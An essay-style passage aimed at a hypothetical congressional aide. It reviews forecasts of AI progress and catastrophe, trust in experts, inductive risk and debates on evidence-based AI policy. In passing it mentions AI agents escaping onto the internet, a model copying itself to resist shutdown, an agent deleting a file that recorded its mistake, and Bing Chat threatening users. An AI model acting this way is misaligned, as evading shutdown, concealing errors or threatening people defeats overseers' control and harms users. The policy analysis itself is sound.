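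The results on climate technology make the AI experts' lead look less impressive. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected more of their technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm of specialists in a field where it happened to be justified.

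Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules. Still, if a researcher tells the aide what AI will be able to do next year, the aide can reasonably ask how that forecast differs from a continuation of the current trend, and why.

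The aide would most like to know whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried. The institute divided participants into quarters by their short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support a campaigner who tells the aide that the best forecasters in the tournament expected a catastrophe, or a lobbyist who tells her that they dismissed one.

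This is a fairly weak test, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and most participants were about equally accurate. A second batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

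### Twenty-two people and their cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

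They forecast the probability by 2100 of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one used elsewhere in the field because it excludes a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of machines. The worried group's forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Even the worried group's small shift owed little to the sceptics, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

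Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement. The organisers looked instead for cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and estimated how much a yes or a no on each candidate would change each side's estimate of the risk. As an example of an informative question, the institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and gives a certain event a 20 per cent chance. The sceptic would raise the risk estimate to 3.4 per cent if the event happened and lower it to 0.4 per cent if it didn't.

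One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about a twentieth. Questions about near-term economic effects and most advances in ability were expected to narrow it even less.

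The sceptics generally said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than a theoretical argument. The escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet in July 2026 looks a lot like one. It may not meet the exact terms of the METR question, and the sceptics might find it unimpressive. But an aide who quotes their 0.12 per cent forecast should at least add that they gave it in 2023.

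Most of the gap came from beliefs that no event before 2030 would settle. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work (the sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the worried group at 88). But they disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

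The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the fact that many large animal species died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance. Some sceptics disliked being called unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

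Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take it as a sign of important new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. That is a sensible use of second-order reasons, but it means the 11 opinions on each side may not be independent.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, whom the institute chose because policymakers would be likely to consult people like them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Not all the experts are AI researchers. Of the 277 whose answers are reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in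 industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Their forecasts differed little by profession.

The experts in that survey, conducted in August and September 2025, forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or less. Many of those with low forecasts said that such problems need deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce.

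It took about a year. In September 2026, AI solved the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

One surprise does not show that a group forecasts badly. If forecasters are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10 per cent likely will happen. Some panellists also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought nearly ruled out the earlier dates, however good AI became at mathematics.

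But the panel's other forecasts about AI's abilities were too low as well. Most of the outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared many forecasts with events. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

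| Question | Median or typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI help with a Millennium problem | 10% chance by 2027 | September 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now | None so far |

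The survey that produced the second row's forecast was still open when METR published its new measurement, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters badly underestimated what AI could do, as the first three rows show, but were nearly right about how much it had changed the economy, as the last two show.

On mathematics, AI researchers as a group did no better than the panel. Todd cites the long-delayed 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Superforecasters and the public did worst overall. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The people with the most money at stake therefore made some of the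 best forecasts, which conflicts with the usual advice about bias. However, Todd chose which forecasts to score, and company leaders have some control over whether their own predictions come true.

In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress. For example, they expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

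### The panel on danger and on government action

The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, is the most useful for the aide because it asked about danger directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
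|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without any assumption about speed, the median expert put the chance at 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. Experts saw a 62 per cent chance, and superforecasters a 70 per cent chance, of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

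In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

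A forecast of what governments will do doesn't establish whether they should do it. The aide needs two forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe, one if the Sanders–Casar bill passes and one if it fails. Even these could mislead her, for a reason Alexander (2026) illustrates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* with an example about elections and the economy. Congress is most likely to pass the bill after a frightening incident, and such an incident would be a sign that AI is dangerous. A good forecaster might therefore give a higher chance of catastrophe if the bill passes than if it fails, even if the bill would make everyone safer.

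The tenth survey asked about AI's benefits, so its answers are relevant to what people might lose from a halt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

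### Forecasts from AI systems

Until recently, an aide who wanted good forecasts on her own questions needed thousands of dollars and several weeks to hire a team of superforecasters. AI systems now offer a cheap alternative. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines, which no AI had won before. In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was so small that it could easily have been chance. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, however, that four of the professionals beat every individual system.

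The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 6 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, three times the expert panel's figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

The aide could already ask such a system about any clause of the bill, but she should treat the answers with caution. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. They also seem to forecast AI itself poorly, as humans do. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The four models in the institute's median also learn from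 much of the same writing, so their forecasts are not independent.

### From accuracy about AI to accuracy about extinction

Even if superforecasters have the best general record, that is a weak reason for the aide to adopt their low estimates of extinction risk. Their record comes mostly from political questions that resolve within months or a few years, and on AI they have done worse than the experts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million questions from four platforms matched events well overall but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters with a good average record may therefore still have a bad one on the subject she cares about.

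Being right about AI's progress doesn't settle whether someone is right about its danger. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted extremely fast progress, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. By its writers' own count, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it predicted. That is an impressive record, and she should take their next forecast of AI's abilities seriously. But the heads of AI companies have a similar record on speed and are still building the systems. Both groups foresaw the fast progress, but they disagree about what it will lead to.

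In the study of 22 people, the two sides agreed almost exactly about whether AI would outperform people at most mental work this century, yet one side's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was more than 150 times the other's. The aide can learn very little from correct forecasts of test scores about what goals an AI system would have or whether people could stop it.

Speed does affect the risk, though. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress up to 2030 will be either slow or rapid. If the aide gives rapid progress a one in four chance, the panel's figures imply a 4 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the events of 2026 persuade her that the chance of rapid progress is three in four, that rises to 8 per cent. Correcting a big mistake about speed would therefore roughly double her estimate of the risk, which is a serious change but far too small to make a sceptic expect disaster.

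The failed forecasts should therefore change how much weight she gives to particular arguments. If a sceptic's low estimate depends on AI taking centuries to overtake humanity, the events of the past year are evidence against it, and she should ask for a new estimate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives her little reason to doubt an estimate that depends instead on the difficulty of killing eight billion people.

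## Arguments about moving from a researcher's findings to a policy

Suppose the aide can defend her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a researcher she trusts tells her that Congress should therefore halt the training of the most powerful models. She may have excellent reasons to believe everything the researcher tells her about AI, but she needs further reasons to support the halt on the researcher's word.

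### Believing a researcher and following their advice

Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes "epistemic trust", which is believing something because an expert says it is so, from "recommendation trust", which is believing that one should do something because an expert says one should.

His main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread. Her doctor explains the possible treatments, and she accepts the explanation without checking it. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will cause months of great discomfort. She has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she suspects that the doctor has thought only about minimising the risk to her health. She can turn down the advice without doubting any of the medical facts or reasoning badly.

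The doctor can advise the patient well without sharing her values. A doctor who would personally put up with anything for a slightly lower risk could still find out what the patient cares about and base the advice on that. Bennett therefore requires the patient to have good reason to think that the doctor has good reason to think the advice fits her values.

Bennett describes three people who accept epidemiologists' facts about COVID but not their advice. The first thinks the experts gave too little weight to personal liberty. The second also wants to keep the health service running, but thinks a less economically damaging strategy would do that better. The third belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that the rules suit people with office jobs, who can work from home. The aide's boss will have constituents like all three. Someone might believe every finding about dangerous models and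 still oppose a domestic halt to AI development. They might put more value on the freedom to build software, expect less careful developers abroad to take the lead, or notice that the people recommending a halt are not the ones waiting for a new medicine it could delay.

The constituent who worries about foreign developers differs from the other two because that worry is about a matter of fact. "Congress should halt training" includes a prediction that a halt would reduce the danger, and the aide can ask someone who knows about export controls and treaties whether it would. More facts might not change the minds of the other two.

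Bennett says two of Elizabeth Anderson's tests for trustworthy experts work as well for advice as for facts, since nobody should take advice from an expert who misleads the public or ignores objections. Credentials and consensus are less useful for judging advice. A doctorate in machine learning is no evidence that a researcher understands what a dairy farmer wants from the next 20 years. If nearly all the experts went to similar universities and live in similar places, their agreement about what to do may partly reflect their shared way of life. Bennett thinks people who feel shut out of that way of life can reasonably be suspicious of such a consensus.

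But he leaves out laws, which complicate his argument. A patient who refuses chemotherapy mostly bears the consequences herself, whereas the aide's boss has to choose for other people. A ban would bind those who rejected the researchers' advice, and a catastrophe would kill people who had wanted to follow it.

### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect statements that sound purely factual, such as "this model is safe to release". Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid making such judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch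 of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

Suppose two teams test the same model and both estimate a 4 per cent chance that it could escape its developer's control. The first team thinks releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. It should then approve any model whose chance of being dangerous is below 10 per cent, so it reports that this one is safe. The second team thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad, so its limit is 1 per cent and it reports that nobody has shown the model to be safe. If the aide hears only what the teams report, she will think they disagree about the model.

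One remedy is for both teams to report the 4 per cent and let other people decide what to do about it. This works fairly well for the aide, who can then apply a limit of her own. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports 4 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4 per cent, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later defended the view that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities, and philosophers still disagree about who was right.

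It does not remove the teams' values entirely. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the consequences of error also matter at earlier stages, when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. In one of her examples, researchers give rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and somebody has to decide whether a borderline growth counts as a tumour. Testers of AI models face similar decisions. If an agent deletes a file that recorded its mistake, they can label this concealment or clumsy tidying. Testers who are most afraid of missing a dangerous model will label more of the doubtful cases concealment, and their 4 per cent might become 7. The aide could ask how many cases were doubtful and what the result would be if the testers had labelled them all the other way.

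This does not entitle researchers to believe what they like. Douglas (2021), in *Science, Values, and Democracy*, holds that a claim about how things ought to be can never by itself support a claim about how they are. If missing a danger would be terrible, a tester may reasonably demand less evidence before raising an alarm, but wanting a ban is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Judgements outside one's own field

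Neil Levy's complaint about "epistemic trespassing" uses a term from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), Ballantyne argues that an expert in a field needs both enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that trespassers lack one or the other outside their own field. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers' studies did not find the effects he claimed, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and carelessness.

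An AI researcher who says that a model deceived its testers is speaking within their field, but one who goes on to say that China would keep to a treaty is probably trespassing. Whether governments should halt training depends on both kinds of claim, as the list of premises near the start showed. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" because answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question that palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

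Almost everyone who gives a complete answer to a hybridized question trespasses on a field outside their expertise. An economist who says a halt would cost too much is assuming something about how dangerous AI is, and so is a lawyer who says prison terms would be excessive. If all trespassers had to keep quiet, almost nobody could recommend any policy on AI, including leaving the companies alone.

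Ballantyne thinks people may investigate questions outside their field, but should be much less confident of their answers. They can also acquire the expertise they lack. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it implied. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who has spent two years working with arms inspectors deserves more attention on enforcement than a more famous colleague without that experience.

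The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never explains who decides which experts own a question, and that he overlooks the benefits of trespassing. Pauling's campaign against nuclear weapons, which won him his second Nobel Prize, offers some support for the second objection. It also went well beyond chemistry, but it is much less obvious that he should have stayed out of it. Ownership is especially unclear for AI risk, because safety researchers, computer security specialists and forecasters can all claim the subject. If researchers in one field claimed it exclusively, they could dismiss good criticism as trespassing.

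A researcher who recommends a ban to an aide might also name an arms control specialist and repeat that person's doubts about enforcement. That researcher is probably a better adviser than one who is equally sure about everything.

### When a policy is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how a risk estimate combines with these other judgements. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the policy, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction by which the policy would reduce the chance, and C the cost of the policy, in the same units as L. On average the policy saves p × r × L. It is worth adopting if this is more than C, or in other words if:

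p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a halt would do 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. If the halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 per cent of its value (from 20 per cent to 19, for example), it would prevent more harm than it does when that chance starts above 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. If weak enforcement meant that the halt would cut the chance by only 0.2 per cent of its value, this threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

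The worried forecasters in the previous section put the risk at 20 per cent, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12 per cent. The table shows what each estimate implies for the two halts and for a much cheaper policy such as a requirement to report accidents.

| Policy | Cost (C) | Cut in risk (r) | Threshold | At 20% | At 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt that governments enforce well | 1 | 5% | 2% | Adopt | Reject |
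| Halt that they enforce badly | 1 | 0.2% | 50% | Reject | Reject |
| Reporting rule | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |

The large gap between the two estimates matters only in the first row. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of catastrophe should still vote against the badly enforced halt, and a sceptic should vote for the reporting rule.

The aide should therefore find out what she can about r before she spends another month on the probability of extinction. The value of r depends on whether foreign governments would join a halt, whether companies would obey it, and what developers would do with the extra time. Machine learning researchers can help with the last question and with the tools that inspectors would need. The other questions are outside their field, and a researcher who estimates the risk very well may have no idea how a particular law would change it.

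The costs and cuts in the table are made up, and nobody has measured r for any real policy. It could be negative if a halt in one country let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. People's estimates of r may also differ for the same reasons that their risk estimates do. Someone worried because companies are rushing might expect a two-year pause to help a lot, while someone who thinks controlling a superintelligence is nearly impossible might expect it to help little.

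Estimating p is also difficult, because it should be the chance of a catastrophe if the policy is not adopted, and most published forecasts already allow for what governments will probably do. Some of the worried forecasters' estimates did this. A reader's comment under an essay on extinction probabilities illustrates the problem with an asteroid. If everyone expects governments to deflect it, forecasters will say that the chance of an impact is almost zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection for that reason.

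The formula also doesn't account for whether a decision can be reversed or who bears its burdens. Congress could lift a pause after a year if the evidence changed, so a mistaken pause would do less harm than a mistaken permanent ban. And many people would object to a policy that puts all its burdens on a few, even if its benefits were greater overall.

### Extinction probabilities in policy

Some critics think governments should not use extinction probabilities in a calculation like this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability estimate must therefore be able to explain where the estimate came from.

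Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, see only three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record cannot justify trusting that judgement, because one cannot tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

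They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always knows the exact probability of an event. The second does too, but never gives an answer below 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. Telling reliably which of them was better would take about 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about L. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so large that a tiny probability would justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a very small chance of eternal life is reason enough to believe in God. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold in the table for the badly enforced halt falls from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and the sceptics would have to support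 it too. How much the lives of possible future people should count is a moral question that forecasters cannot settle.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reporting rule in the table is similar to the policies they favor. But they also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and another reader asks in a comment how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

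A more basic objection is that a government that refuses to use a probability still has to vote on the bill. If it accepts the other numbers in the first row and rejects the halt anyway, it is acting as though the risk were below 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that, as they say in a footnote, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That position is respectable, but it rests on a judgement that a needless restriction is worse than a missed danger, or at least easier to avoid. Rudner described this sort of judgement, and someone who fears the missed danger more can reject it without making a mistake about forecasting.

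Events have also weakened part of their case. They advised anyone who still used such estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', but the experts predicted AI's progress better. They also trusted forecasts of AI milestones more than forecasts of extinction, but forecasters have since been badly wrong about several milestones, mostly because they expected too little progress. These errors are a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

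They still seem right to demand an explanation. If a constituent asks why the government should halt an industry, "the median researcher said 5 per cent" is a poor answer. The aide would do better to describe what the models have done and why engineers could not prevent it, and to check whether the bill makes sense across a range of probabilities.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A related argument concerns how much evidence governments should have before acting on a risk from AI. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. A halt would be such a policy. They also asked for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools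 such as search engines.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but it is much harder to detect one that subtly describes the group's members in less flattering terms. And a disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

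The law can make this worse. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about what they write down, because an engineer's email about a dangerous design may later help someone sue. Unless a rule requires companies to document dangers, they have a reason not to.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for governments, such as requiring developers to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report incidents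 and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

They also compare calls for evidence to the campaigns by which tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from a letter about AI and which two come from old arguments against acting on smoking and climate change, which is quite hard. The comparison is a useful warning about delay, but it can't show that the letter was wrong, because honest scientists also ask for more evidence, and people who opposed a needless panic must often have used the same words. The complaint about interests is more specific. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI businesses that their article did not disclose.

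The two camps have moved closer since then. The evidence-based group now lists its members' outside interests and accepts that industries have used inconclusive evidence as an excuse for inaction. It recommends many of the same measures as its critics, including testing before release, more public disclosure and a system for reporting harm. It also proposes protecting outside researchers from legal action when they test a model's safeguards in good faith, which currently often requires breaking the company's terms of service.

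Another of the group's ideas is to agree in advance what the government will do if certain evidence appears, as governments already do for natural disasters. This could help people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. For example, a sceptical legislator and a worried one might both vote for a law that pauses training if inspectors find that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. The sceptic would expect the pause never to happen. They would have to write the condition carefully, though, to avoid arguing during an emergency about whether it had been met.

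Neither side's argument supports the whole Sanders–Casar bill. Its review process for new models would produce evidence, so both sides should see some value in it. The pause and the permanent ban are substantive measures, and the aide needs to argue for them from the size of the danger and what they would achieve. Process rules help only if there is still time to act on what they reveal, so a better incident database will not satisfy someone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible.

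### Technologists in government

Even after evidence is collected, people can disagree about who should interpret it. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argues that American officials rely far too heavily on technologists. He is a computer scientist himself, and wrote the essay as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia. He counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 people then on the White House's advisory committee on AI.

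Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared computing service for researchers outside the big companies. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. But the service was proposed because high costs might be keeping newcomers out of AI, and whether they are is a question for economists. The task force's 104-page report described in detail how to run the service and had two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt adds that, according to market research, the cost of computing is usually not a big obstacle. That is debatable, since few universities could afford to train a leading model, but he is right that the task force should have looked into it.

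*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* makes the best case for the other side, arguing that governments need technical knowledge to choose their priorities, write rules that companies can follow, and check that they do. The paper mentions the Boeing 737 as a warning. American regulators left much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

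The Boeing case suggests that hiring fewer technologists would not reduce a regulator's deference to them. A regulator without engineers has to believe the company's engineers, who have more reason to mislead it than its own engineers would. Mittelsteadt accepts that most government bodies have too little technical capacity, and objects mainly to giving technologists nearly all the senior posts. That objection is compatible with hiring more engineers. The aide could ask for some seats on the Sanders–Casar bill's advisory board to go to people who have enforced a treaty or run a regulator, and for the new department to hire enough engineers to question what the companies tell it.

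### Ends, means and elections

Even if technologists always made good decisions, there would be a democratic objection to letting them rule. Douglas points out that in every kind of democracy the governed can remove the people who govern them. She thinks it would be devastating to give scientific experts the power to make laws without that check. Scientists can leave a question open until they agree, but a legislature often has to vote before its members agree, and the losers need to know they can try again. Facts alone do not settle the vote, because a citizen can accept every fact about the world and still deny that it should be different.

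A common solution is for citizens to choose the ends and for experts to advise on the means. Voters might decide, through their representatives, how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, and experts would then work out which rules keep the risk below that level. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a system like this in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the best technical methods. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the goals because many of the choices involved are "deeply value-laden".

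The division between choosing goals and deciding how to meet them works for some questions, such as which test best detects a particular kind of deception, but it is hard to maintain for others. Goals like "keep AI under human control" are too vague to apply directly. If a company's AI agents need permission to spend $10,000 but not $9,000, someone has to decide whether they are under control, and that person is partly choosing the goal. In Hadfield and Clark's system, that person might work for a firm that the company pays.

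People also care about the means a policy uses, apart from whether they work. A voter might strongly want AI under control and still oppose imprisoning programmers for 20 years or having inspectors monitor every large data centre. An expert who presents these measures as technical details takes a political decision away from the voter.

Citizens also cannot always choose their goals before hearing from experts. The aide's constituents may want both a halt and new cancer drugs, and they have no reason to decide which matters more until somebody tells them how long a halt would delay the drugs. Experts would have to go back to the public several times as the trade-offs became clearer. Each time, their advice would reflect some of their own values, for the reasons Rudner and Douglas gave, so they should say how serious they assumed each possible error would be.

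Elections correct mistakes only after people have made them. If AI caused extinction or a permanent loss of human control, no later election could correct it, so supporters of democracy have a special reason to be careful about those risks. A ban is easier to reverse because a later Congress could repeal it, though repeal would not bring back patients who had died waiting for a treatment.

The objection to rule by experts also applies to the present arrangement, in which a few companies decide which models to train and how much danger to accept. The people who run these companies are mostly experts whom voters did not choose and cannot remove. Leaving the decision to them is no more democratic than handing it to a board of safety researchers. Voters can at least vote out members of Congress who support a foolish ban.

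## Experiments on how the public responds to researchers' warnings

The aide's boss needs votes, so he will want to know whether researchers' warnings change voters' minds. Several teams have tested this or a similar question by showing people a message and then asking what they believe.

A voter may leave a researcher's talk more worried because she deferred to the speaker, because the argument convinced her, or because the story frightened her. Experimenters have to present the same message under different names to find out whether the speaker made a difference. They would also have to check whether reliable speakers influence voters more than unreliable ones before concluding that voters defer to the right people.

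### The gateway belief model

Most of the evidence on how people react to agreement among scientists comes from research on climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposes that people who learn that climate scientists agree become more inclined to think that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it, which then makes them more willing to support action. In this model, the belief that scientists agree is a "gateway" because it affects support only through those other beliefs and that worry.

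The team tested this on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups read some version of the statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions, on scales from 0 to 100, before and after reading.

The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. In the team's statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with only 0.12 of a point more belief that climate change is happening, and each extra point of worry with only 0.19 of a point more support for action. Combining the effects along every path in the model gives a total effect on support of about half a point out of 100.

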